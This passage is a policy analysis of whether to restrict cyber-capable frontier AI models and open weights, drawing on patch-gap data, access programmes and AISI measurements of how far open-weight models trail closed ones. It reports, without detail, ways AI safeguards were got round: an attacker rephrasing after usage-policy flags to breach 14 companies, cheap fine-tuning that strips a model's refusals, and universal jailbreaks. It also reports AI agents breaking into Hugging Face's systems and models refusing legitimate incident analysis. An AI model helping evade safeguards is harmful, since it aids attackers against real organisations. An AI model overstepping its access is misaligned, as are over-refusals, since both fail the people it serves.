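A temporary restriction could have a lasting effect because code fixed in the meantime stays fixed, whoever gets the model later. According to a Just Security article, the approach suits hacking unusually well, since a model that finds flaws is almost as useful for patching as for attacking, but it probably would not work as well for other dangerous capabilities.

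But a fix protects only the machines that install it, and it can help attackers target the rest, as Xiao and colleagues' Firefox experiment showed. Restriction can also give users longer to install each fix while attackers lack a model like Mythos Preview.

How much longer is uncertain, because attackers were already getting faster. According to figures cited by IAPS, the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its confirmed exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. Those averages cover only exploited flaws, and IAPS reports that attackers actively used about 1 percent of the flaws catalogued in 2025. So a user who is slow to patch may escape attack through most flaws, but for the few that attackers want most, the patch gap was already dangerous before Mythos-level models spread.

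Software updates can undo the security gained during a restriction. Suppose a product has 100 flaws that a model can find, and its maker removes 80 during the restriction. If each month's updates add five more and nobody keeps searching, the product will have 100 flaws again after sixteen months, even though the old fixes still hold. The case for restriction is therefore stronger for old code that rarely changes, like the part of OpenBSD where a flaw had survived for 27 years, than for a product that adds features every week.

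Makers can avoid this by checking new code before they ship it. IAPS considers this the most effective long-term measure, because one fix by the maker saves thousands of customers from installing a patch. It works only while the maker's model is at least about as good at finding flaws as the attackers' models, so makers would need good access again each time models improved.

Researchers could test whether fixes have a lasting effect by running the same model on the same products a year later with the same budget. If the model found as many serious flaws as it did the first time, the fixes would not have given those products lasting protection.

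### Whether the time is long enough

AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed frontier models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In June, AISI official Andrew Strait gave a similar estimate of five to seven months (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*).

Many organisations that run industrial equipment patch too slowly for this. In a 2024 survey of 150 respondents that IAPS cites, only 15 percent of organisations applied patches monthly or more often, and in most sectors the usual interval was a quarter or longer. Nearly half of respondents blamed a lack of staff or expertise, and nearly half worried about stopping their equipment. A plant that patches once a quarter may take three months to install a fix. In that case, a four-month gap leaves one month for someone to find the flaw and for the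 maker to write and test the fix, while a seven-month gap leaves four months. Some older equipment will never get a fix because its maker no longer supports it.

Slow patching therefore makes this premise false for some users but not for others. Goldstein quotes Lucas Nelson, a cybersecurity investor, as saying that AI is speeding up the discovery of flaws while repair "still moves at human speed". IAPS warns that finding more flaws could even make the problem worse if makers and users end up with a backlog they cannot clear.

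Frontier models also keep improving. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by how long human experts need, was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the best models would handle tasks 1.8 times as long after four months and 2.8 times as long after seven. Defenders with continued early access would then have much better tools than attackers using older models. Bernardi and colleagues hoped that frontier systems would fix flaws faster than widely available ones could exploit them. But a hospital would still have to wait for a maintenance window to install the fixes, and attackers will eventually get the better models too.

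The most direct test of whether restriction bought useful time would be patch installation records from the day an equally capable model became freely available. If most exposed machines still lacked fixes for flaws that defenders had found during the restriction, their users had too little time to patch. Those users might still have used the time to improve their backups or recovery plans, in which case they would recover from attacks faster.

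## The case that restriction costs defenders more than attackers

Restricting a model also keeps it from most of the people who protect computer systems. In April 2026, about fifty organisations had Claude Mythos Preview, while thousands of companies with their own security staff, and the independent researchers who look for flaws in other people's software, had to use weaker tools. Critics of restriction think attackers lost much less, because they had other ways to get what they needed.

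Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found that large American firms with early access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms that Anthropic's terms barred. Supporters of Glasswing can count that as a success, but it also suggests how many flaws the barred firms left unfound. Independent researchers who had worked only on the members' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. They moved to software the model had not reached, so some vendors outside Glasswing gained attention from human researchers.

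### Joshua Saxe's asymmetry argument

Joshua Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that a new hacking ability is not obviously harmful, since its effect depends on who adopts it and how fast. He expects defenders to do better than attackers because they far outnumber them and have more computing power. Defenders also control the software under attack, so they can use AI to search it for flaws before they ship it. Saxe started the team at Meta that tests models for hacking ability and later left to co-found Abundant Security, so he may have a commercial interest in the question.

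Defenders also have more to gain from access than attackers do. Two days after the June suspension, Saxe wrote in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that testers hired to break into a company succeed alarmingly often. If skilled attackers can already enter almost any network, more zero-days would help them little. He argued that if a shortage of zero-days had been holding attackers back, AI should have produced a visible surge in break-ins by then, and he saw none.

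Attackers can also turn to open-weight models. Saxe puts these "only a few months behind" closed ones, and attackers can train them further for hacking. He thinks attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on a closed service where staff watch for abuse. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes hackers on forums swapping advice about GLM-5.2.

Saxe concludes that developers should sell their best closed models widely, with monitoring, abuse detection and a rapid response to misuse. He also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models. He accepts that this would help some attackers, but he is more worried about Chinese-controlled models running commands on Western servers. He compares current fears to those over encryption in the 1990s and over Metasploit, a toolkit of ready-made exploits, and thinks the case for openness was right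 both times. He says he would support locking down a model if the evidence ever favoured it.

In the notation used earlier, Saxe claims that putting a monitored closed model on general sale would leave U(c) unchanged at the date of the first open-weight equivalent. If so, restriction would not delay attackers, while excluded defenders would wait the whole of U(c) − F(c). This requires that monitoring works and that open-weight models lag closed ones only briefly. If open weights were three years behind, many more attackers would presumably try to use the closed service.

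A short lag also limits the harm to excluded defenders, since they can download the same open-weight models as attackers. With a four-month lag, a software maker outside Glasswing waits four months for each new level of ability, then gets it at the same time as attackers and so has no head start.

Restrictions had a more immediate effect on Hugging Face in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its staff asked commercial frontier models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines. In *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) uses the title phrase to describe how increasingly restrictive models hinder security teams during an incident. Vetting can prevent such refusals, but only for a company that enrolled before the attack.

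### Who a restriction delays

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives a condition for when withholding a model favors sophisticated attackers over defenders. When a developer withholds a model, these attackers find an adequate substitute through theft, distillation or a rival's release at an average rate of λ_S per year, while the broad mass of defenders finds one at a rate of λ_D. The average waits are 1/λ_S and 1/λ_D years, so restriction gives these attackers more time with the capability than it gives defenders exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D.

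If the developer publishes the model instead, the expected capability this adds for a group at time t is

q × e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the model is to the group, and e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would still have no substitute by time t. Commey's illustrative values for the rate λ are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. If q is 1 for both, publication adds 0.39 for the attackers and 0.50 for the defenders after one year, which is the pattern Saxe describes.

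Opportunistic attackers change the result because they lack the means to find a substitute. Their λ is close to zero, so publication adds nearly the full 1. Whether release is wise then depends partly on how much damage these attackers do with what is released.

Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing weights with safeguards ranked best in 43.6 percent of them, giving selected defenders a head start before publication in 31.3 percent, lasting controlled access in 18.3 percent, and publication with minimal restrictions in 6.8 percent. These shares are not probabilities, and they changed considerably when Commey changed the range of assumptions. The four policies also do not distinguish between a monitored service sold to everyone, which is Saxe's main proposal, and access for a few.

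In 2026 the most likely substitute was often the same for everyone: a Chinese model on a public website. Once such a model is released, even an unskilled attacker can get it, and the difference between λ_S and λ_D matters much less than who uses the model first. Commey also tested a case in which attackers and defenders receive the weights together but need different amounts of time to use them. Immediate release with safeguards did better than a head start for defenders only when defenders needed less time than attackers.

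### What monitoring misses

Attackers have not always avoided monitored services. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent against about thirty organisations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the group left an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work to the model. Despite its state backing, the group chose a service that Anthropic could monitor. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded, but the attacks were already under way when Anthropic detected them.

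A less skilled attacker did better, breaking into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 (Uren, 2026, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*). This account comes from the security firm OALABS, which had a copy of his working files. Over more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. The man misrepresented his purpose, and after a flag he rephrased and carried on.

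Neither case tested safeguards like those Anthropic later put around Fable 5. But Uren's explanation, that criminals and professional testers make much the same requests and differ only in intent, should apply to newer models too. Uren uses this to argue against strict filters, but it is also a reason to check who the user is, as the vetted access programmes do. Saxe's plan for wide sale would make those checks harder.

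Saxe's argument is also weak on speed. IAPS considers the central risk to be that defenders will not keep pace with attackers, who have stronger incentives to automate and face fewer barriers. One reason, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is that power companies and hospitals need reliable tools, and the lack of standard quality checks for AI makes AI tools hard for them to adopt. An attacker can use a tool that fails half the time. PentesterLab (2026) still thinks defenders have an advantage, but warns that attackers are getting much faster at working out a flaw from its published fix.

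Saxe accepts part of this. In a later interview with ChinaTalk, he said that AI favours defence in principle but is slow and difficult to put to use. A large bank may have hundreds of security staff, while a regional hospital network may have an IT person and a colleague who has picked up some security. He thought it reasonable to assume that cybercrime would get much worse over the next few years. He still believed that releasing Mythos and GPT-5.6 earlier would have done more good than harm, since attackers mostly relied on deceiving people and on known flaws. By the end of October, Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) was describing a wave of critical flaws as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise.

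### Whether it is already too late

Others oppose restriction because they think dangerous cyber capabilities have already spread or soon will. They often cite the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), a joint call to action issued on 22 June by the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). In it, the heads of the agencies wrote that they expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

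They asked business leaders to disconnect systems that don't need to be exposed, install patches faster, deal with equipment that no longer gets updates, limit who can reach critical systems, and rehearse for a breach. They also urged organisations to use AI to defend themselves. They did not name Mythos, mention open weights, or take a position on who should have access to frontier models.

Commentators read more into the agencies' statement than it said. Uren wrote four days later that the agencies believed nobody could still confine these abilities to benign users, and that "the genie is out of the bottle." The agencies may think so, but their advice would be just as sensible if restriction held for another six months. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'Act now'*, presented the statement under a headline saying that models specialised for cyber attacks were months away, but the statement was about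 frontier models in general.

Uren argues, independently of the agencies, that governments should prepare for a world in which everybody can run a model as good as Mythos 5 at home. An evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in January, found it competitive on structured security tasks with American models released one or two months earlier, though weaker at finding and exploiting flaws. He thinks the man who attacked 14 companies could now get the same help from a model on his own computer.

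This argument assumes that no delay remains for ordinary hacking and that a short delay, of unstated length, remains for the most advanced hacking. Evidence from June supported the first assumption much better than the second. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and found its cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out about four months earlier, in February. GLM-5.2 was still less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview, the model whose restriction Uren called moot.

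Starting from AISI's estimate of four to seven months, Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme of the Aspen Institute, concluded that finding flaws was no longer defenders' main difficulty. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 confirmed serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Several maintainers asked the company to slow down. The median time to fully fix flaws on the US government's list of those already under attack had risen from 32 days to 43.

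Aspen Digital wants the government to help critical infrastructure operators get models, the software that lets models use tools, and training in how to judge the models' findings. It warns that models without people who can check the results would deliver "noise without signal." It also doubts that defenders can rely on numbers alone, which counts against Saxe's first premise, though the two favour similar policies.

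Governments can prepare and restrict at the same time. President Trump's June executive order on early government access to models also created a clearinghouse to coordinate fixing flaws. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* urges defenders to act on their head start, though OpenAI profits if they use its products to do so.

Aspen Digital's figures are also weak support for wider access to flaw-finding models, since more people searching the same code would mostly lengthen maintainers' backlog. Access would help more with work that doesn't depend on a maintainer, such as watching a network for intruders or investigating a break-in.

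Commey's model also shows when preparation behind a restriction is worthwhile. Let selected defenders finish deploying their protection at a rate of μ per year, and let the developer release the model to everyone after τ years. The chance that a defender finishes before both the release and the attackers' own substitute is

μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

In Commey's illustrative values, defenders take about five months on average to finish repairs, and sophisticated attackers take about a year to find a substitute for the restricted model. A four-month restriction then gives defenders a 50 percent chance of finishing in time, and a seven-month restriction gives them a 63 percent chance. If defenders take two years on average and attackers find a substitute in three months, even a year-long restriction gives defenders only an 11 percent chance, and extending it barely helps. Uren and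 Aspen Digital are right that faster repair would help defenders that slow far more than a longer restriction would.

### Power over who gets access

*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that limited releases, export controls and strict filters let a few companies and US agencies decide who may use advanced AI and what it will answer. At launch, Anthropic did not notify users when Fable 5 passed their requests to an older model on suspicion of distillation. AI researchers protested at being misled, and Anthropic apologised and made those switches visible two days later.

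Governments can misuse the same controls. The June suspension followed a public clash over the military's use of Claude, and the Stimson Center is concerned that officials could use safety rules to punish a company that displeases them. It also thinks that work on limiting access takes effort away from resilience, and notes that the administration had proposed cutting $700 million from CISA, the US civilian cyber security agency. The proposed cut may well have been unrelated to access limits, which cost the government little.

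The suspension showed other countries that Washington could withdraw a model without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI is in the United States and China, so few other countries could realistically train a replacement. The Stimson Center expects some to turn to Chinese models. Well before June, Just Security reported that European allies felt sidelined over Mythos and that the administration was resisting a plan to add 70 organisations to Glasswing. Just Security also expected smaller organisations to move onto cloud services run by the few companies with early access, which would concentrate responsibility further.

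This argument allows for the longest delay of the three. The Stimson Center cites an estimate that open models trail by six to nine months, and expects an open equivalent of Mythos within a year. It concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind, but objects to making restriction a habit, because the power to grant or refuse access could outlast any particular lead. A company that loses access to its model during an attack also has a serious problem, even if access returns in 18 days.

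Z.ai made a version of this case alongside GLM-5.3 in August. In a post that Axios quoted, it wrote that an open world with open attack surfaces "must also have an open shield." It argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, and that a handful of closed providers should not control them. Its "Open Source Shield" programme would audit selected projects and give developers access to a model for defensive work, according to Baptista and Chen. Z.ai sells AI services and gains customers when American models are unavailable. It also restricted access itself, through the two-week delay to the weights and a plan to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users.

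Wide access raises its own fairness problem, because the people harmed by attacks often couldn't use the model themselves. The Next Web reports the closed developers' reply to Z.ai, which is that publishing a capability gives it to everyone, including attackers. A bank with a large security team may gain more than it loses. A small hospital can download the same model but has nobody to run it. It may now face attackers who previously lacked the skill to break in, and its patients have no say in the developer's decision to publish.

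Access could be widened without being opened to everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski propose that allied countries negotiate guarantees against sudden withdrawal of access, while keeping open-weight models in reserve and pooling computing resources regionally. Such guarantees would address much of the allies' complaint, but they would not help defenders in countries the US government distrusts, who would still depend on open-weight models.

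## The case for extending limits to open weights and distillation

Saxe and Uren cite open-weight models as a reason to loosen the limits on closed ones. Others look at the same models and conclude that the limits should cover open-weight developers as well. Suppose n sources would each make a capability c available without restriction, on dates U₁(c), U₂(c) and so on. Outsiders get it on the earliest of those dates:

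U(c) = min(U₁(c), U₂(c), …, Uₙ(c))

If three rivals would publish equally capable weights in July, August and December, a rule that stops only the first delays public access by one month. Stopping the first two delays it by five months. Stopping only the second and third doesn't delay it at all, because anyone can download the July model.

In 2026 the developers likely to publish first were mostly Chinese. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models, in a ranking that two US House committees used in November. If hacking ability follows roughly the same order, a law that bound only American developers would hardly change U(c).

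### Who wants wider limits

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities." The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes the test behind his view, in which SaferAI found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. Closed models have weak safeguards too. Far.ai, another nonprofit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in models from xAI and Google, though those companies can still repair their filters.

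The two House chairs, Republicans Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, are more concerned about China. On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. In the foreword, the chairs compare these models to Huawei's network equipment, which spread because it was cheap and worked, until Congress spent $5 billion replacing it. They write that Chinese developers are making powerful cyber capabilities "freely available", and that nobody can still assume these models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. They also mention breaches at several large South Korean financial institutions, where an attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

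OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar warning in mid-August, but he advised preparing for open weights and did not call for limits on them. He wrote that an open-weight model due at the end of the month would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape," and linked to Z.ai's GLM-5.3. According to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*, the post gave security teams ten recommendations, such as clearing their backlog of known flaws and using an AI agent. OpenAI had also signed an industry letter that summer asking the US government not to restrict open weights prematurely.

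Few people openly support a ban on open weights. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* asks who leads the opposition to them and answers, "Nobody's admitted to it." Intermediate proposals are easier to find. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls for "selective openness", in which developers, regulators and others would keep openness where they can make it safe. An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban a terrible idea but says developers of open models should have the same duty to reduce risks as everyone else. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models reportedly excludes open models.

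### The commercial interest of closed developers

Limits on open weights would help closed developers' sales whether or not the limits made anyone safer. GLM-5.3 scored 60 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on an index of economically useful tasks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.3 cost $0.68 per task and Opus 5 cost $2.34, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

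Dean Ball, the former White House official who criticised the June suspension and now works for OpenAI, has called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. The International Center for Law & Economics says this misunderstands how markets create value. Whether or not Ball is right, his argument concerns investors' returns and would apply equally to an open-weight model with no hacking ability.

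According to The Next Web, Anthropic used to object mainly to the theft of its intellectual property but now gives safety as its main worry about open weights. It did not sign the industry letter supporting them. Open-weight models undercut its own, so its warnings deserve some suspicion, but Papadatos and the House chairs have no models to sell. Supporters of open weights also have commercial interests. Microsoft, which organised the letter, and NVIDIA, which signed it, both make money when people buy or rent computing power to run downloaded models.

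### Which measures reach a developer abroad

Most of the proposed measures would not directly bind a developer in another country:

| Measure | Who carries it out | Effect on a developer abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back weights | The developer | Binding only if its own government requires it |
| Filtering training data | The developer | Binding only if its own government requires it |
| Policing distillation | US developers and agencies | Less access to American models' outputs |
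| Restricting access to chips | US government | Less computing power for training |
| Procurement bans | Governments and their contractors | Fewer customers |
| International agreement | Governments | Binding if its government signs and enforces it |

US officials have concentrated on distillation. In September, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American frontier models since 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) lists Moonshot and Z.ai among them. CyberScoop reported that the agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement." Brookings, however, says that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese researchers' published work contains real innovations. Policing distillation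 would also slow the spread of hacking skills only to the extent that training on a model's outputs transfers them.

American companies can block distillation without Beijing's help, because it takes place on their own services. But the House report describes developers hiding behind proxy networks and fraudulent accounts, and O'Brien reports for the Associated Press that unauthorised distillation is hard to pick out among a vast number of legitimate requests. Sharing information between American companies could help. Stricter screening would also catch some ordinary work, since developers routinely use one model's outputs to train or check another. Chinese developers also have other sources of training data. Bot Mutiny notes a Forbes estimate, cited in the House report, that American data-labelling firms sell them about $500 million of it a year.

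Punishing the companies after they copy a model is harder. In April, a draft House bill proposed identifying Chinese and Russian entities that copy American models and considering sanctions against them, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). Two weeks later, Uren (2026) doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that the US government's plans would frighten Chinese labs. Z.ai was already on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, when it released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

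Restricting access to chips may be more effective. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). A company short of computing power may take longer to train each model, which would count as a slowdown as defined here. The rule does not affect models that companies have already trained. Khawam, in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), likewise argues that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

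Procurement bans have a different purpose. The House report recommends barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). This could protect the government from a flawed or manipulated model, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading GLM-5.3.

A ban would be hard to enforce even among law-abiding companies. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they used Chinese models without paying the developers, so there was no sale to trace. The coding company Anysphere built its main model on a Moonshot model, and the public learned of this only when an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model. The House report therefore also recommends an AI bill of materials, a list of the models inside a product.

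The report's first group of recommendations, headed "Build the American Alternative," would increase the supply of open weights. American companies could replace the Chinese models in their products, but attackers could download the American ones too. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) wants the government to make safer open-weight models a national priority. That would do more to reduce hacking, provided the safety features survived modification and attackers had no equally capable Chinese model to use instead.

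CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to set security testing practices for cloud providers that run models from untrusted developers, and to publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. Because some open-weight models need specialised hardware, many users will rent it, and an American host can watch for attacks much as a closed developer does. Attackers could still rent from a host abroad or buy their own machines.

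An agreement with Beijing could cover Chinese developers, who are beyond Washington's reach. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in July Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. Chinese companies would have to obey these restrictions, but Chinese state hackers would presumably keep their access. Beijing's priorities also differ from those of American safety advocates. Xi Jinping has backed open weights, and Graham Webster of Stanford notes that China's AI rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse. Any agreement would also have to cover every country with a developer close to the frontier.

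### Z.ai's two-week hold

Even without any such agreement, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks in August. Subscribers could already use the model through Z.ai's service, but only the security partners testing it got the most sensitive exploit features, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly justified a delay on safety grounds before.

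For those two weeks, Z.ai could still block a dangerous request, strengthen its safeguards or change its mind about publishing. It also launched a public ledger of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects. But two weeks is little time to repair software. Even Mozilla takes a median of 19 days to ship a Firefox fix.

Once Z.ai published the weights, its access tiers applied only to people who kept using its service. The House report says it cost an estimated $4,400 to cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest model from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent, according to Bot Mutiny. Holding the weights back longer would have given defenders more time but would not have made those refusals harder to remove.

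Z.ai had also created much of the problem by deliberately training GLM-5.3 to find flaws. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, training rewarded the model for exploiting flaws, which made it better at writing exploits than the company had intended.

### Moonshot's training filter

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October, less capable of hacking by removing cyberattack material from its training. According to The Next Web, this cut the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent, compared with 33 percent for its predecessor.

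The new model gained 48 points over the old one with the filter and would have gained 57.5 without it, so the filter removed about a sixth of the improvement. The effect looks larger when measured by the failure rate, which doubled from 9.5 to 19 percent, but an attacker can often try again after a failure.

Most of the improvement must have come from something the filter did not remove. The most likely source is general programming skill, because a model that can find and fix a bug in a large program already has much of the skill needed to exploit one. If so, a developer that wanted to remove most of the hacking ability would have to make its model worse at programming, and would lose customers to rivals that did not.

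Filtering has an advantage over training a model to refuse. Refusal training leaves the ability in the weights, where a user can easily unlock it, whereas a user has to teach a filtered model what it never learned. That takes suitable training material and some expertise. Published exploits would supply part of the material, and the test scores do not measure how much effort it would take to restore the missing 9.5 points. Filtering could also make the model worse at recognising attacks, and so less useful to defenders.

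The filter affects every downloaded copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, including copies in countries where American law doesn't apply. But Moonshot chose to filter, and no Chinese developer, including Moonshot, is required to filter future models.

### Old copies and defenders' needs

No new rule can remove GLM-5.3 from the computers that already have it. Supporters of limits can reply that a downloaded model does not improve by itself, so controlling later releases would still keep more capable models from attackers.

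GLM-5.3 is an awkward example for supporters of these limits. Z.ai made it entirely by training GLM-5.2 further, which more than doubled the model's score on a test of exploit writing. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so others could have started from the same model, but they would have needed a great deal of computing power and a large collection of simulated workspaces for the model to practise in. Z.ai's staff could not build enough of these workspaces, so the company used AI agents to build some. A criminal gang probably couldn't repeat that work, but a government might.

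Defenders use open models too. The industry letter described in Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It still opposes prohibition, arguing that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Clem Delangue heads Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to investigate its July breach. He says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated because a hospital can't adapt as fast as a ransomware crew, which can change its tactics in a week.

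Vetted access to closed models would meet this need only for defenders whom American companies and the US government accept. An article in Just Security argues that ending American open-weight development probably would not slow China and would push users worldwide toward Chinese models. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers on 2 December to preserve access to open weights, stressing that they lower costs across many industries (Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

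A limit could instead apply only above a set level of hacking ability. If governments had set it at the level of Mythos Preview, Hugging Face could still have downloaded GLM-5.2, which was less capable. But defenders without vetted access would be restricted to models below the threshold, even against attackers who had stolen a stronger model or found a way past its safeguards.

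## How the gap between closed and open-weight models is measured

Estimates made in 2026 put open-weight models three to ten months behind closed ones. The estimates differ partly because the gap depends on the skill being tested. A model can be close to the frontier at programming and far from it at planning a long attack. The rest of the difference comes from how researchers choose tasks, decide that two models are equal, and count the months between them.

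### From test scores to months

A researcher gives many models the same tasks, with the same tools, number of attempts and token limit. The researcher then sorts the closed models' scores by release date to see what the frontier could do at each point in time. The gap for an open-weight model is the time between its release and that of the earliest closed model that did equally well.

On one set of hacking tasks, for example, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights 131 days later, on 16 June. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives this lag as 4.3 months. It is an estimate of U(c) − F(c), in the notation used earlier, for the level c that GLM-5.2 reached. The estimate assumes that published weights were the first unrestricted source and that no closed model had reached that level before Opus 4.6.

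Ihle and colleagues (2026), in *how far behind are open models*, use a finer version of this method on 17 general benchmarks. They divide each benchmark's scale into steps, usually of five percentage points, and measure the time between the first closed model passing a step and the first open-weight model passing it. DeepSeek's R1 passed several steps in January 2025 that OpenAI's o1-preview had passed in September 2024, so the gap for each of those steps was about 4.3 months. They discard a step if a major model that would probably have passed it first was never tested on that benchmark.

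They record each gap under the release date of the open-weight model that closed it. Using the closed model's release date instead would make recent gaps look short, because only the shortest of them have closed so far. But their method only shows how long ago the best closed models were as good as today's best open-weight model. A developer deciding whether to restrict a new model wants to know how long others will take to match it, and nobody can measure that until they have.

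GLM-5.2's lag of 4.3 months behind Opus 4.6 is a guide to how long rivals might take to match a restricted model, provided that the next level of capability is no harder to reach than the last. It doesn't measure a delay caused by restricting access, because Anthropic put Opus 4.6 on general sale.

### AISI's study of July 2026

AISI tested two models that seemed likely to lead the open-weight field in hacking when they came out, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. It used 70 narrow tasks, which test skills such as finding and exploiting flaws, attacking websites, breaking weak encryption and working out what a program does without its source code. AISI sorts the tasks by the experience a person would need:

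| Level | Typical person | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little knowledge of security | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at all four levels. AISI judged V4-Pro comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Import AI places V4-Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. That would put V4-Pro's lag between 5 and 8.5 months.

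AISI also ran the models on The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network that Mythos Preview had completed in April. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, and the attacker starts with a foothold inside it. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking.

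AISI's headline figure of four to seven months combines two separate results for GLM-5.2, which was four months behind on the narrow tasks and seven months behind on the range. V4-Pro was more than seven months behind on the range. The shorter figure is probably more relevant to skilled attackers, who can plan an attack themselves and use a model for the difficult technical parts. Someone who needs the model to do everything would have to wait longer.

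AISI gives the range result less weight because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. It also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. The ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so progress on them may not carry over to attacks on a well-defended company.

AISI's figure of six to ten months for 2025 comes from internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September. AISI did not assume that the gap would keep narrowing. The closed models that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched all came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made their large advances in April, and AISI warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would match those advances.

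The open-weight models were also cheaper to run:

| Test | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| A task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| A task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | V4-Pro: $0.28 |
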